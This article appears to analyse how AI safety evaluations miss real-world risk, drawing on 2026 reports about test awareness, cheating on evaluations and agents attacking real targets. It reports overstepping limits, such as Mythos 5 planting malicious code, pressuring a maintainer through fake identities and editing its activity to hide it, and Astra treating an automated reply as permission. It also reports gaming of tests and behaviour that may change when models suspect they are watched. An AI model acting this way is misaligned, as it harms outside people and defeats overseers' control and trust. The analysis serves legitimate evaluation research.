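The obvious explanation is that Opus 4.6 is somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. Anthropic offers another, which is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A real criminal's request may look as contrived as a tester's, and the model would then be equally suspicious of it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. When Anthropic ran the same experiment during a set of biology questions, it found no evidence that the model had been sandbagging.

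Newer models seem to notice tests more often, or at least to mention them more. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research found Astra substantially more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to recognise in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. Disguising a test is also difficult. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

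Hidden behaviour can also raise a score. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer key gets credit for a skill it may not have, so testers have to read transcripts of suspicious successes as well as failures.

### Harm that nobody requested

Refusal training teaches a model how to respond to harmful requests. But an agent may choose a harmful way to complete a legitimate task, which leaves no harmful request to refuse. In its account of Astra's release, OpenAI therefore treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate routes to serious cyber harm.

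#### The live-internet runs of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI let the agents use the internet, because a human attacker could, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents also acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

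In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

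The activity had gone on for up to three days before AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the agents as they worked.

Sol's two unsanctioned actions both came from one of its 35 runs (3%), while Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

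AISI's setup also made the behaviour more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look solvable only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need the instruction. OpenAI points out that the prompt did list the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope.

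Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. The setup was risky, as he says, but that doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior. Some acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The risky setup also doesn't fully explain why an agent would deceive a volunteer programmer to solve a puzzle on a simulated network.

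#### Astra in simulation

AISI then tested Astra before its release in a simulation where no attack could reach a live system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. In 29.2% of runs with its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which spreads malicious code through software that other people use. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

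AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the permitted targets to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

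These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's test of whether models stay within their permitted target, in which Sol often went beyond it and Astra never did. Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks, and a more capable model would score higher even if it was no more inclined to try. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general at a higher rate than the older models. A perfect result in one test of obedience is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

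AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment wasn't real. It might have been more reckless because nobody could get hurt, or more careful because someone was probably watching. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

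### When the test itself is the hazard

OpenAI thinks its production safeguards would have stopped its agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which implies that at least some of those safeguards were off during the test. This doesn't establish which ones were off, or whether the agents were helpful-only or had normal safety training, so the incident isn't evidence that helpful-only training makes agents attack other people's computers.

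Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. Help Net Security reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

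| Test | Internet access | Safeguards known to be off | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Allowed on purpose | Cyber classifiers | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Agents escaped the test | At least some production safeguards | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Connected by mistake | Cyber safeguards used on released models | Unauthorised access to real systems |
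| AISI, simulations of Astra | Simulated only | Cyber classifiers | Completed attacks in 29.2% of runs |

The Anthropic incidents may be weaker evidence about a model's intentions than the others, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may attack a real company without realising that the company exists. The evidence about what the agents believed in AISI's July runs is mixed. A company that is attacked faces the same problem whatever the model believed.

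All these tests had reduced safeguards, but that doesn't show that the missing safeguards caused the trouble. Capability tests usually run with safeguards off, and they also give agents the hardest hacking tasks, so either could be the cause. Testers would have to repeat the same tasks with safeguards on to separate the two. Still, a capable agent that has been told to break into something, can reach the internet and has no filter is dangerous, however much the filter would have helped.

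Serious incidents seem to be rare in tests. Anthropic scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. But most of the agents in those transcripts may have had no real internet access, so dividing four by 9.2 million would give a misleadingly low rate.

Testers can still test models without safeguards, but they need to contain them in other ways. AISI is adding tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. OpenAI has connected its internal monitoring of Astra to an alert system that lets staff stop the work, and it requires alignment tests before internal use.

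Such controls make tests less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and an agent that can't download a tool may fail at something it could otherwise do. I expect some capability scores to fall slightly as a result, which seems acceptable to avoid attacking volunteers.

Even alignment tests designed to find unrequested behaviour can miss it. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before allowing wider internal use of the model as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on connected systems are hard to reproduce in a day. The article therefore argues that developers should rely more on gradual release and live monitoring than on pre-deployment tests.

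OpenAI has partly done this by monitoring all of Astra's tool use in its public products for misaligned behaviour. It also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This improvement on ordinary coding tasks is consistent with AISI's results, because such tasks rarely give an agent a reason to attack anyone.

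### Harm from harmless requests

Someone can also split a harmful project into requests that are each harmless. A fraudster might ask a model to summarise a company's public staff page, translate a polite payment reminder, and draft a notice about new bank details, all of which any office worker might ask for.

A normal refusal test would miss a fraud split into separate requests, because the model is right to answer each request in isolation. A test of needless refusals would even lower the model's score for declining them. A capability test of the helpful-only version might show that the model can help with the whole fraud, but it wouldn't show how much of that help the deployed system provides across separate requests.

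OpenAI tests a related problem with conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. Astra did much better than earlier models on these tests. OpenAI also uses a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations, but it can only combine signs that OpenAI can see. Someone could send each request from a different account or to a different company, or do the most suspicious part with an open-weight model.

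To measure this properly, testers would have to judge the finished project instead of each answer. They could give red-teamers a goal and access to the deployed system, let them divide the work however they liked, and compare their results with those of people using only the internet. Anthropic's automated attacker is a partial version of this test for cybersecurity.

A chatbot can cause harm without giving out dangerous information, for example by encouraging a lonely person to depend on it or by agreeing with someone's delusion. Testing a helpful-only model reveals little about these harms, because they don't come from information that the deployed model refuses to give. It may even mislead, since training against refusals seems to make models more willing to validate delusions.

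OpenAI has other tests for some of these harms. It trains Astra not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and it applies stricter rules to users it believes are under 18. In tests with those rules in place, Astra did better than Sol in all six areas OpenAI measured, including emotional reliance. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions.

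Like OpenAI's other deliberately difficult tests, these don't measure how often the problem occurs. They are also a poor way to measure dependence, which can develop over months of conversations that each look acceptable. Measuring it would require following users over time and comparing them with similar people who used the chatbot less or not at all.

### From capability to risk

Dangerous capability is only one part of risk. Someone also has to want to cause harm, get access to the model (or to an unprotected copy, by stealing it or working for the developer), obtain any materials needed, do the practical work and avoid being caught.

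Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of making a workable plan, a 10% chance of obtaining the materials, a 20% chance of doing the practical work correctly and a 30% chance of avoiding detection. If these chances are independent, the attacker succeeds 0.12% of the time:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0012

Now suppose a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 80% and changes nothing else. Each attacker's chance of success rises to 0.48%, four times what it was, though more than 99% of attackers still fail. If the model also leads ten times as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks rises fortyfold.

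People tend to emphasise the 99% if they think the tests exaggerate the danger, and the fortyfold increase if they think the tests understate it. The numbers are invented, and in reality the chances affect each other. For example, a better plan might need materials that are easier to get, and a model that helps with troubleshooting would also improve the practical work.

Motive is particularly hard to predict. Terrorists have mostly preferred cheap, simple and familiar methods, which is a reason to doubt that they will be quick to use AI for exotic weapons. But running a modified open-weight model on a private computer is also cheap and simple, so that preference may not keep them from using AI for long.

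#### Do the tests overstate or understate the danger?

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test that AISI published in December 2026. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and connected them to Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had no login details and had to gain control of the Windows systems in the network's research section.

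The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which suggests a true success rate of at least about 78% under these conditions. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

There are several reasons to think this overstates the danger to a real company. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to notice the attack and respond. AISI had turned off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. And unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services.

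The lack of a security team may be the most important of these. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

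Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The gap between test and reality looks even wider in biology, because the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gained at most a modest benefit from models that could already answer difficult questions.

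The tests may understate the danger because they may not draw out everything a model can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards its results as the models' minimum capabilities. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. An attacker could also keep finding ways to get more out of a model for months after the testers had finished.

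AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The prediction was wrong even though AISI's own experts had designed the test, which is a reason to distrust confident claims about what models won't be able to do next year. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The network has no defenders, which makes the test too easy, but many small companies have no security team either.

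I find both arguments fairly convincing because they mostly address different things. Capability scores probably underestimate what the strongest models can do with more time and better tools. But people overestimate the danger when they treat a high score as if the attacker had already obtained the model, entered the network and escaped notice. Mathur quotes AISI on these barriers in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, but doubts that they would do much to stop an attack.

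The barriers are lower in cybersecurity than in biology. A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, at little cost, and the attacker needs no laboratory. The main remaining obstacles are getting access to the model, breaking into the network and avoiding detection. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from starting points both outside and inside the network, which should show how well models can break in. To measure how well they avoid detection, the test would also need active defenders.
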